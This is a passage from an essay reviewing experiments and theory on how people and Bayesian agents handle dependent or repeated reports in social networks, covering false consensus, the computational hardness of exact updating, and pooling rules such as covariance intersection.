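If people neglect the dependence between reports, those late in a line should learn less when everyone sees more of the earlier guesses. Dasaratha and He (2019) tested this prediction with 1,040 people in *An Experiment on Network Density and Sequential Learning*. Participants were placed in lines of 40, and each guessed which of two equally likely answers was correct. Each person saw some of the earlier guesses and a private signal that, used alone, would give the right answer 69% of the time. The chance of seeing any given earlier guess was 25% in the 130 sparse lines and 75% in the 130 dense lines.

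The last eight people in each line were right about 78% of the time in sparse networks and 73% in dense ones. Seeing other people's guesses made them more accurate than their private signal alone would have, by 8.7 percentage points in sparse networks but only 4.1 in dense ones. People near the start of the line were more accurate in dense networks than in sparse ones, and people near the end were less accurate, so accuracy over the whole line was about the same. The naive model predicts this reversal. If everyone had been rational, people near the end would have done far better in either network. Dasaratha and He calculate that the fortieth person in a dense network would then have been right at least 97.5% of the time.

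To check that dependence was responsible, they ran another version in which the first 32 people saw nobody else's guesses. The last eight therefore saw conditionally independent guesses, and seeing more of them helped. The last eight were right 72.5% of the time in dense networks and 68.2% in sparse ones.

People in this version also evidently gave others' guesses far too little weight, an error that the naive agent doesn't make. Those in the dense networks saw about 24 independent guesses. If each guess was right 69% of the time, following the majority would have made them right about 97% of the time, but they were right only 72.5% of the time. In the main experiment too, the last eight people went against their own signal in only about 13% of their decisions. People can therefore trust others too little and still fail to notice that the others have copied each other. Trusting others too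 little limits the harm done by overlooking the copying, because someone who mostly follows her own signal passes on more new information.

### People who discount shared evidence

Other experiments show that people can allow for dependence, at least when somebody points it out. In *Sensitivity to Shared Information in Social Learning*, Whalen, Griffiths and Buchsbaum (2018) told participants about two urns. Five sixths of the balls in one urn were red, and five sixths of those in the other were blue. An experimenter filled a bag from one urn, and three informants each said that it was the red one. The participant then saw a blue ball from the bag. Whalen and colleagues varied what the informants had seen and heard:

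- In the independent condition, each informant sat in a separate room and saw a different ball.
- In the shared testimony condition, each saw a different ball but also heard the previous informants' answers.
- In the shared data condition, all three saw the same ball.

Suppose each informant names the urn she thinks more likely, and goes by her own ball if the evidence is balanced. Three independent answers of "red" and one blue ball give odds of 5 × 5 × 5 / 5, or 25 to 1, in favor of the red urn, which is a credence of 96%. If the informants hear each other, the third will say "red" whatever ball she sees, so only the first two answers count and the right credence is 83%. If all three saw the same ball, there is one red ball against one blue, and the right credence is 50%. A naive agent would have a credence of 96% in all three cases.

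In their first two experiments, Whalen and colleagues found that people gave less weight to informants who had seen the same ball, but may not have done so for informants who had heard each other. In a third experiment, they changed the task so that the correct answers differed more, and people then gave less weight to informants who had heard each other as well. The earlier experiments may have failed to show this partly because the correct answers differed too little, since a fall from 96% to 83% is harder to detect than a fall from 96% to 50%.

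People also respond to a shared background. In *The Impact of Partial Source Dependence on Belief and Reliability Revision* (Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch, 2020), participants received reports from three economists who were certain that the stock market would crash within six months, or from three biologists who were certain that Norway's salmon population would grow. Participants then learned that all three experts had studied at the same school. In the first of two experiments, each with 100 people, they also learned whether the school was good or bad. A bad school lowered their belief in the claim and their trust in the experts more than a good one did.

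The second experiment is the stronger test, because participants did not know whether the school was good or bad. Participants still lowered their belief and trust when they learned that the experts had gone to the same school. Those who learned that the experts had gone to different schools didn't lower their belief. The reaction to the shared school is broadly what Bayes' rule requires, since a bad school could have misled all three experts at once.

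However, Madsen and colleagues tested only whether people revised their beliefs in the right direction, not whether they revised them enough. They also mentioned the shared school immediately before asking for a new rating, and began the question with "Given the fact that they all studied at the same school". Participants could hardly overlook the school, and some may have taken the wording as a sign that they should change their minds.

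### Four articles that quote one expert

Readers of news or social media often have to notice for themselves that several reports share a source. In *The Illusion of Consensus*, Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019) gave participants invented articles about whether Japan's economy would continue to improve. In the "true consensus" condition, four articles said that it would, each citing a different expert, and one said that it would not. In the "false consensus" condition, the four positive articles all cited the same expert. In the "no consensus" condition, participants read one article on each side. The 80 people in each condition rated their agreement that the economy would improve from 0 to 100.

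Compared with no consensus, a true consensus raised agreement by 15 points and a false consensus raised it by 13, and the two-point difference was not statistically significant. Participants could identify the experts they had read about with better than chance accuracy, so they hadn't just overlooked the names. In another experiment, Yousif and colleagues asked participants to identify the experts before giving their ratings, and the difference was still only three points. The result held even for people who had just said that a true consensus was more believable than a false one.

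Treating true and false consensus alike is not necessarily a mistake. If several journalists quote the same expert because they have checked her record, their choice is some evidence that she is right. Yousif and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with student essays about a Swedish tax policy. The students were not experts and had cited sources because their instructions required it, and all the positive essays contained the same six facts. Agreement now differed by one point between true and false consensus, and a false consensus still raised agreement by 11 points over no consensus.

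Desai, Xie and Hayes offered another explanation in *Getting to the source of the illusion of consensus* (2022). They argued that people may be unsure whether several original sources are independent of one another. When the researchers made that independence clear, participants gave more credence to a claim backed by several original sources than to one backed repeatedly by the same source.

Participants' doubt about the original sources is reasonable. Four economists who forecast the same country's growth probably use the same official statistics, so four forecasts may be worth little more than one. This doubt explains why a true consensus was no more persuasive than a false one, but not why repeating a single source was persuasive. Someone who thought the four economists were largely repeating each other should have been about as confident as someone who had read only one of them. But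 participants were 11 to 15 points more confident after reading four positive articles than after reading one, whether or not the articles had the same source.

Yousif and colleagues also found that people did discount repetition when a claim was about something a person could see directly, such as an event with witnesses. People may find it easier to understand that four people repeating one eyewitness add no evidence than to judge how much four writers add when they all rely on one economist.

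### When people notice dependence

People can respond to dependence but respond too little, so evidence that they respond to it is compatible with evidence that they neglect it. The median participant in Enke and Zimmermann's correlated condition had a χ of 0.68, meaning she made about a third of the necessary correction. She could have passed as sensitive to dependence in an experiment that tested only whether people changed their answers in the right direction.

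Averages can also hide how many people allow for dependence. In Fränken and colleagues' first experiment, the average rating moved towards Planet Red when participants learned that C could see B's ratings, as the rational model predicts. But the analysis of individuals showed that a minority of participants produced most of the effect. The averages in the urn and school experiments could likewise come from a few people who correct fully, many who correct slightly, or a mixture of the two.

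People are best at allowing for dependence between reports when there are few reports and they are told plainly how the reports are connected. In the urn experiment, participants were told that the informants sat at one table and looked at one ball, and in the school experiment, a sentence described the connection. People do worse when they know the connection but have to work out for themselves that it matters, as in Enke and Zimmermann's experiment with intermediaries. The false consensus experiments show that people can also fail to allow for dependence when they are able to name the source.

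In groups, too, the complexity of the setting seems to affect how people treat dependent reports. Dasaratha and He describe a laboratory experiment by Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker in which people acted in turn. When each person could see everyone who had gone before, many responded correctly, assuming the earlier people were rational, though some counted the same information repeatedly. In a more complicated network, where four people acted at once, the naive model fitted more of the choices than the rational model did. People in that network rarely engaged in anti-imitation, though the correct response sometimes required it.

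## Whether agents could correct for dependence

Hahn holds that nobody in a large network could do much better than a naive agent. Pilditch and colleagues give the fullest version of the argument:

1. People don't know who talks to whom beyond their own contacts, so they can't tell which reports share an origin.
2. Even with a complete map of the network, they couldn't carry out the calculations that Bayes' rule requires.
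3. Even when the network is small enough for the calculations, a Bayesian network can't tell a listener how far to discount a report from someone who has already combined other people's reports.

If these premises are true, a listener can't be blamed for not finding the exact answer. But it doesn't follow that she should treat every report as independent, because another approximation might work better.

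### What a listener can do without a map

The first premise is true of most people. The 75 villages in *Seeing the forest for the trees?* (2018), a survey about people's knowledge of their own social networks, had an average of 196 households, each linked to an average of 19.5 others. That makes about 1,900 links per village, so a villager who knew only her own household's links would know about 1% of them.

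An agent who doesn't know how people are connected need not assume that they are unconnected. A Bayesian who suspects that her witnesses share a source can give that possibility a probability and average over it. *Bayesian Evidence Accumulation on Social Networks* (Karamched, Stolarczyk and colleagues, 2018) shows that a rational agent who sees only part of a network has to average in this way over what the people she can't see may have decided.

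Suppose an undecided listener hears neighbours report a bear. She thinks there is a 10% chance that they are all repeating one report, which is 75% accurate, and a 90% chance that each of them looked separately with the same accuracy. The probability of two such reports is:

bear: 0.1 × 0.75 + 0.9 × 0.75² = 0.581

no bear: 0.1 × 0.25 + 0.9 × 0.25² = 0.081

The likelihood ratio is about 7.2, and her credence should be 88%. The table gives the results for other levels of suspicion.

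| Initial chance that all are repeating one report | After two reports | After ten reports |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (naive agent) | 90% | 99.998% |
| 1% | 90% | 96% |
| 10% | 88% | 83% |
| 50% | 81% | 76% |
| 100% | 75% | 75% |

A 1% suspicion that the reports share a source barely changes the odds of a bear after two reports, but cuts them after ten from about 59,000 to 1 to about 25 to 1. With a 10% suspicion, ten agreeing reports justify less confidence than two. Even if there was a bear, ten separate witnesses of this quality would all report it only 6% of the time, so unanimous reports are evidence of a rumour. The naive agent therefore reaches her credence only by ruling out a shared source from the start, not merely by being ignorant of the network.

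A listener also knows something about the network around her. Li and Tan (2020), in *Locally Bayesian learning in networks*, study agents who know their neighbours and the links among them, and who treat this local network as if it were the whole network. Each agent uses the full history of her neighbours' reports to pick out what is new in the latest ones. After Anna tells Ben her result, she expects him to agree with her, so she does not count his agreement as new evidence.

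Li and Tan prove that such agents learn correctly if the network is a "social quilt", in which groups where everybody knows everybody join together like the branches of a tree. They fail if the network contains interlinked circles, however many correct signals they receive. In a ring of four people, for example, Anna talks to Ben and David, who both also talk to Carol. Only Carol has any evidence, worth 3 to 1 in favour of H. Ben and David each move to 3 to 1 after hearing her. Anna can't see that they share a source, so she counts their reports as two independent pieces of evidence and moves to 9 to 1.

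The hidden part of a network matters more when information travels further. In *Treasure Hunt*, Mobius, Phan and Szeidl (2015) gave noisy information to members of a real social network, and it travelled no more than two steps. In such cases a listener would mostly need to know whether her own contacts had talked to each other or to the same person. A rumour that people are keen to repeat may travel much further.

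### Working back to the original evidence

The second premise is about agents like those in Rahimian, Jadbabaie and Mossel's *Complexity of Bayesian Belief Exchange over a Network* (2017), who know the whole network, how reliable everyone's evidence is, and that everyone reasons perfectly. Each agent receives one private signal at the start. In every round, she tells her neighbours her exact credence and then updates on theirs. She has to work out what signals people originally received, because those signals are conditionally independent and she can safely multiply their likelihood ratios.

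She can do this by elimination:

1. She lists every combination of signals that the group might have received, given her own.
2. For each combination, she works out what everyone would have said in every round.
3. She crosses out the combinations that would have led her neighbours to say something different from what they did say.
4. She adds up the probabilities of the remaining combinations, first supposing that H is true and then supposing that it is false. The ratio of the two totals is her likelihood ratio.

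In a small example, Anna hears from Ben and Carol, and none of the three has any evidence of their own. Ben has heard from David and Emma, and Carol has heard from Emma and Fred. David, Emma and Fred each have a signal that is right 75% of the time. Ben is 90% sure of H, so David's and Emma's signals must both favour H. Carol is 50% sure, so Fred's signal must cancel Emma's. Only one of the eight possible combinations fits, with two signals for H and one against, so Anna should be 75% sure. If she were naive, she would multiply Ben's odds of 9 to 1 by Carol's even odds and be 90% sure, counting Emma's signal twice.

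If Ben and Carol had both been at 50%, two combinations of signals would have remained possible. Either Emma's signal favoured H and the other two opposed it, or the reverse. Anna would have had to add up their probabilities, which in this case balance and leave her at 50%.

With yes-or-no signals, each extra person doubles the number of combinations on the list, so an agent with thirty others in her group starts with more than a billion. For each combination, she must also work out which combinations everyone else could have ruled out. Rahimian and colleagues' upper limit on the running time therefore grows roughly fourfold with each extra person.

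No method is likely to be fast for every network, even if it avoids the list. In *Bayesian Decision Making in Groups is Hard*, Hązła, Jadbabaie and colleagues (2017) prove that the problem is NP-hard, so a fast general solution would also give fast solutions to thousands of other problems that computer scientists believe have none.

Their proof hides one of these problems inside a network. Imagine a town where guards stand on street corners, and every street needs a guard at one end or the other. It is NP-hard to tell towns where guards on 85% of the corners are enough from towns that need guards on at least 99.9%. Hązła and colleagues turn such a town into a group of agents:

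- Each corner becomes an agent with a private signal, which is "yes" with probability 0.4 if H is true and 0.3 if H is false.
- Each street becomes an agent who hears the agents at its two corners and says whether H is more likely true or false. She favours H if at least one of them had a "yes", because even one "yes" and one "no" are slightly more probable if H is true (0.24 compared with 0.21).
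- A final listener hears all the street agents say that they favour H.

The listener can infer that every street has a "yes" on at least one end. How strongly this supports H depends on how many corners had a "yes". If the town needs guards on nearly all its corners, nearly all the signals must have been "yes". If it needs fewer, there were probably fewer. Hązła and colleagues add one more witness, whose evidence against H is weaker than the evidence for H in the first case and stronger than it in the second. In a large town, the listener should then be almost certain that H is true in the first case and almost certain that it is false in the second. She can't tell which case she is in without working out how many guards the town needs.

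Even a roughly right answer is therefore hard to get. In the first exchange, people's opinions rest only on their own signals, so multiplying them is exactly right. The difficulty can begin with the second exchange.

Hązła, Jadbabaie and colleagues (2018), in *Reasoning in Bayesian Opinion Exchange Networks Is PSPACE-Hard*, proved a stronger result, that Bayesian reasoning is PSPACE-hard for agents who say only which answer they favour. PSPACE-hard problems are at least as hard as working out who can force a win in certain games, where a player has to consider every reply to every move. A listener in a network faces a similar problem when she has to work out what Ben concluded, and Ben had to solve a hard problem about what Carol concluded.

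These are worst-case results. Hązła and colleagues note that their 2017 proof uses special networks and combinations of signals that would hardly ever occur, and they leave open how hard the problem is on average. If NP-hard problems have no fast solutions, the theorems rule out a fast method that works for every network. They don't show that an ordinary committee or group of friends would find the correction too hard.

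### Networks where the correction is easy

Exact updating is fast in networks that Hązła and colleagues call transitive, where each agent hears directly from everyone her contacts hear from. An agent in such a network can keep a separate list of possible signals for each neighbour instead of a list of combinations, and the time she needs grows only with the square of the group's size. Eyster and Rabin's line of speakers is transitive because each person hears everyone before her, so the difficulty of the calculation can't explain why the speakers there update naively.

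In some other networks, agents who report exact credences can correct for repetition with a simple rule. In each round, an agent looks at how much each neighbour's log-odds have changed since the last round. She subtracts the part of each change that came from herself or from people she hears directly, and adds the rest to her own log-odds. The rule is exact if nobody outside her circle of contacts can reach her through more than one of them. Otherwise she may face the same problem as Anna in the ring of four.

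The type of evidence also affects whether agents can correct for dependence. In *Efficient Bayesian Learning in Social Networks with Gaussian Estimators*, Mossel, Olsman and Tamuz (2010) consider agents who estimate a quantity, such as tomorrow's temperature, with normally distributed errors. If the agents know the network, they can update exactly with ordinary matrix algebra, whatever the network's shape. They all reach the average of the original estimates after at most 2 × N × D rounds, where N is the number of agents and D is the largest number of steps between any two of them.

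Correcting for dependence can be simple, as in the star of five people from DeMarzo and colleagues' model, where naive averaging ended at 23.85 degrees instead of the correct 22. A Bayesian at the centre would reach 22 after the first round, as the naive agent did. The other four would then copy her, and she would ignore their next estimates because she already had all their evidence, so everyone would be at 22 after two rounds.

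Mossel and colleagues also find that in tree-shaped networks most agents learn very little about most other agents' original estimates, even though all of them reach the best combined estimate. So it can be enough for an agent to know the total evidence without recovering each piece.

*Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) replaces the requirement of perfect Bayesian reasoning with forms of calibration. Broadly, an agent is calibrated if the things it calls 80% likely happen 80% of the time. Agents can meet these conditions with fast algorithms, and the paper proves that agents that meet them reach agreement within the same bounds as perfect Bayesians.

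People can agree without having combined their evidence. Suppose Alex and Jessie each toss a coin in private, and the question is whether the coins match. Each thinks the probability of a match is 50%, so they agree immediately and learn nothing, although showing each other the coins would give them the answer. *Collaborative Prediction* (2025) studies when agreement between agents with these weaker abilities does combine their information.

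Agents can also use calibration to correct for dependence without knowing how their sources are connected. A naive listener whose ten friends all report a storm is 99.95% sure of one. If she keeps a record and finds that storms follow only 80% of such reports, she can use 80% the next time, without ever learning that her friends all read the same forecast. But she needs many similar cases with known outcomes, which a juror hearing a single case doesn't have, and her friends must keep getting their news from the same places.

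### Danny's verdict

For the third premise, Pilditch and colleagues extend their storm example, in which Alex and Jessie may have read the same forecast. The listener now hears only from Danny, who has heard from both of them and tells her to expect a storm. Her Bayesian network needs a table of the probabilities that Danny says "storm" after each combination of reports. Pilditch and colleagues set these at 70% if both friends reported a storm, 50% if one did and 30% if neither did.

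With these numbers, Danny's report makes an undecided listener 57% sure of a storm, whether his friends read one forecast or two. Pilditch and colleagues say this is because the table is the same in both cases. They argue that the listener could get different answers only by entering different numbers by hand, and that to choose them she would already need to know how much the dependence matters.

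But the answers match only because of the particular numbers in the table. Each report of a storm adds 20 percentage points to the probability that Danny says "storm", so the answer depends only on the average number of such reports, which is the same in both cases. With other tables, the dependence between the friends changes the answer even when both cases use the same table.

| When Danny says "storm" | Friends read separate forecasts | Friends read the same forecast |
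|---|---|---|
| With probability 70%, 50% or 30%, as above | 57% | 57% |
| Only if both friends report a storm | 82% | 76% |
| If at least one friend reports a storm | 63% | 64% |

In the last row, the shared forecast makes Danny's report slightly stronger evidence, because two separate forecasts give him more chances of a false alarm.

Pilditch and colleagues have a deeper objection that doesn't depend on the numbers. Danny's table describes how he does respond to his friends, but a sensible Danny would respond differently if he knew that they had read the same forecast. A Bayesian network represents the listener's beliefs about Danny but doesn't represent his own reasoning. If she fills in the table by working out what he ought to say, it describes an ideal Danny instead of the real one.

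This is a limit of the diagram, since Bayes' rule lets a listener build one model of how Danny reasons and use its results to fill in the table in another model. Suppose Danny says "storm" only if he is at least 80% sure. If he knows his friends read separate forecasts, their two reports bring him to 82% and he speaks. If he knows they read the same one, he reaches only 76% and stays silent. A naive Danny reaches 82% and speaks in both cases.

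Now suppose the listener knows that the friends read the same forecast, and that Danny knows it too, but she isn't sure whether he is naive. If he says "storm", she can infer that he is naive and that both friends reported a storm, so she should be 76% sure. She makes the right correction without having it specified in advance and without assuming that Danny is rational. Rahimian and colleagues' method of elimination uses the same idea when it simulates everyone's reasoning, but it assumes that everyone is rational.

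The listener still needs some idea of how Danny thinks. Experiments such as Enke and Zimmermann's, in which most people corrected only partly for overlapping reports, could help her choose the probabilities.

Pilditch and colleagues accept that there may be technical ways around the ban on loops in Bayesian networks. One is to give each person a separate node for each day, so that the arrows run from Anna on Monday to Ben on Tuesday and then to Anna on Wednesday. The third premise therefore adds no barrier beyond those in the first two, which are that the listener has to know enough about other people and be able to do the calculations.

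### Naming sources and passing on arguments

Speakers can make the listener's task easier by saying where their information came from, as when several people attribute a bear sighting to John. Pilditch and colleagues recommend this as a practical remedy that doesn't require a full theory of dependence.

Naming the evidence behind a report works only if everyone in the chain remembers the detail and repeats it. In *Treasure Hunt*, people passed on second-hand information imperfectly. If someone leaves out John's name, the report looks like a second sighting. Someone whose opinion rests on ten reports would also have to name all ten. And naming the evidence doesn't reveal a shared background, such as two doctors having had the same training.

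Mobius and colleagues compare a model in which people label information with its source with a naive model in which they count it again each time it reaches them by a different route. They show that researchers can't tell which model is right without allowing for information that gets lost on the way. Someone who responds only once to news that could have reached her twice may have recognised the repetition, or may have heard it only once.

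Speakers can go further and pass on the evidence itself. *A Bayesian Agent-Based Framework for Argument Exchange Across Networks* (Assaad, Fuchs and colleagues, 2023) presents NormAN, a framework for simulating groups whose members exchange arguments instead of verdicts. A Bayesian network describes the simulated world and determines what evidence is available in it. An agent who recognises an argument she has already heard has no reason to count it again, as in Assaad and Hahn's simulations with ten labelled pieces of evidence.

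A Bayesian network can also represent how arguments depend on each other. In the earlier example of the prints by the pond, an agent whose network includes the possibility that a child made them with a stamp will give the second argument for a bear less weight than the first.

Karamched and colleagues note that the problem becomes mathematically trivial if everyone passes on all their evidence, since everyone then has the same information. Real people rarely have time for this, and Assaad and Hahn's groups could stay divided when agents shared only their strongest evidence. Sharing arguments instead of verdicts is also of little use to a listener who can't judge them, such as Goldman's novice, who counts experts because she can't follow their reasoning.

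Pilditch and colleagues suggest prediction markets as another possible remedy, because a trader with strong evidence that the price is wrong has a reason to bet heavily against it. This works only if some traders notice the repetition. In Enke and Zimmermann's experimental markets, correlated reports still distorted prices after ten rounds.

### Pooling odds instead of multiplying them

A listener who knows nothing about how her sources are related can pool their opinions with a weighted geometric mean. She raises each source's odds to the power of a weight and multiplies the results, with weights that sum to 1:

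pooled odds = (first odds)^w × (second odds)^(1 − w)

Suppose everyone starts at even odds and two sources each end up at 4 to 1. Multiplying their odds gives 16 to 1, a credence of 94%. Pooling them with equal weights gives √4 × √4, or 4 to 1, a credence of 80%. Pooling is right if both sources rely on exactly the same evidence, but too cautious if their evidence is independent.

Multiplying the odds gives each source a weight of 1. The rule from the equal-correlation model, which divides the total log-odds by 1 + (n − 1)r, covers the cases between multiplying and pooling. With r = 0.5, two sources at 4 to 1 justify odds of about 6.3 to 1, or 86%. Pooling also has the advantage of counting a shared prior only once. If both sources started at 1 to 99 and had evidence of 4 to 1, each would report odds of 4 to 99, and pooling would leave those odds unchanged.

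Engineers use a version of this rule to combine estimates from different sensors. When robots share estimates of their positions, a robot's own estimate can come back to it as part of another robot's, a problem called "data incest". Julier and Uhlmann proposed a method for such cases in 1997, now known as covariance intersection. For a single quantity, it works with the precision of each estimate, which is 1 divided by its variance:

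pooled precision = w × first precision + (1 − w) × second precision

The usual rule for combining independent estimates adds the two sensors' precisions in full. With covariance intersection, the pooled estimate is on average at least as accurate as its stated precision implies, however the errors are correlated, provided that neither sensor's stated precision is too high. For normal distributions, the method is equivalent to a weighted geometric mean of the two densities.

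For example, suppose one sensor locates a robot with a variance of 1 from north to south and 4 from east to west, and another has a variance of 4 from north to south and 1 from east to west. With equal weights, the pooled precision in each direction is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.625, which is a variance of 1.6, lower than the 4 in each sensor's weaker direction. If the errors were independent, the engineer could have claimed a variance of 0.8, so the guarantee halves the precision she can claim.

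Even with the guarantee about precision, a listener can believe the wrong side of a yes-or-no question. In the earlier example, three neighbours repeated the shopkeeper's report of a bear, while two others looked for themselves and saw none. Pooling the five reports with equal weights gives odds of about 1.25 to 1 in favour of a bear, or 55%, when the correct credence is 25%. To reach the right side, the listener would have to give the reports unequal weights, and to choose those weights she would need to know who had repeated whom.

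Uninformed people also dilute the opinions of informed ones. If Anna has evidence that makes her 67% sure and Ben has none, both end up at 59% after pooling with equal weights, and they stay there however often they talk afterwards. That is closer to the correct 67% than the near-certainty they reach by multiplying, but it wastes some of Anna's evidence.

### Right answers with the wrong probabilities

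Domingos and Pazzani (1997) defend naive classifiers in *On the Optimality of the Simple Bayesian Classifier under Zero-One Loss*. Zero-one loss counts every wrong choice as equally bad, regardless of the classifier's confidence. By this measure, a naive classifier does as well as possible whenever it gives the right class the highest probability, even if that probability is far from correct.

One of their examples has two identical features and a third that is independent of them. In terms of testimony, Anna gives evidence for H, Ben repeats it and Carol gives separate evidence. If Carol also supports H, the naive agent is overconfident but on the right side. If Carol opposes H, the naive agent goes wrong only if Carol's evidence outweighs Anna's when counted once but not when counted twice. For example, suppose Anna's evidence is worth 2 to 1:

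| Carol's evidence against H | Correct credence in H | Naive credence in H | Same side of 50%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 to 1 | 57% | 73% | Yes |
| 3 to 1 | 40% | 57% | No |
| 5 to 1 | 29% | 44% | Yes |

If Anna's and Carol's evidence were each equally likely to justify any credence from 0 to 1, the naive agent would end up on the wrong side about 10% of the time.

Mueller-Frank and Neri (2021), in *A general analysis of boundedly rational learning in social networks*, offer a normative foundation for a similar rule, under which agents treat other people's actions as if they rested only on private signals. Their agents choose between two actions, so this too defends the rule as a way to choose and doesn't show that the agents' credences would be right.

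The defence is weaker in a network because the number of copies can keep growing. If Anna's evidence reaches the naive agent a hundred times, Carol's has to outweigh a hundred copies to change the agent's mind. In the limit, the agent ignores Carol and favours the wrong answer 25% of the time. If naive learning is fairly robust among real people, as Fränken and colleagues suggest, then something must limit this repetition or people must give others' opinions less weight.

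A person's credence can affect what other people hear, whereas a spam filter's verdict on an email doesn't return to the filter as new evidence about that email. In an earlier example, David heard about Anna's one result from both Ben and Carol, and became 80% confident in p when he should have been 67% confident. Both figures favour p, but if he speaks only when he is more than 75% sure, his overconfidence leads him to repeat a claim he would otherwise have kept to himself. His listeners then have another report to count that derives from Anna's result.

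The defence also fails when someone uses the credence itself to set a price or decide on a precaution. After ten reports of the same forecast, a naive agent would think it fair to risk nearly £1,900 on a storm to win £1. The correct odds are 4 to 1, so she should risk no more than £4.
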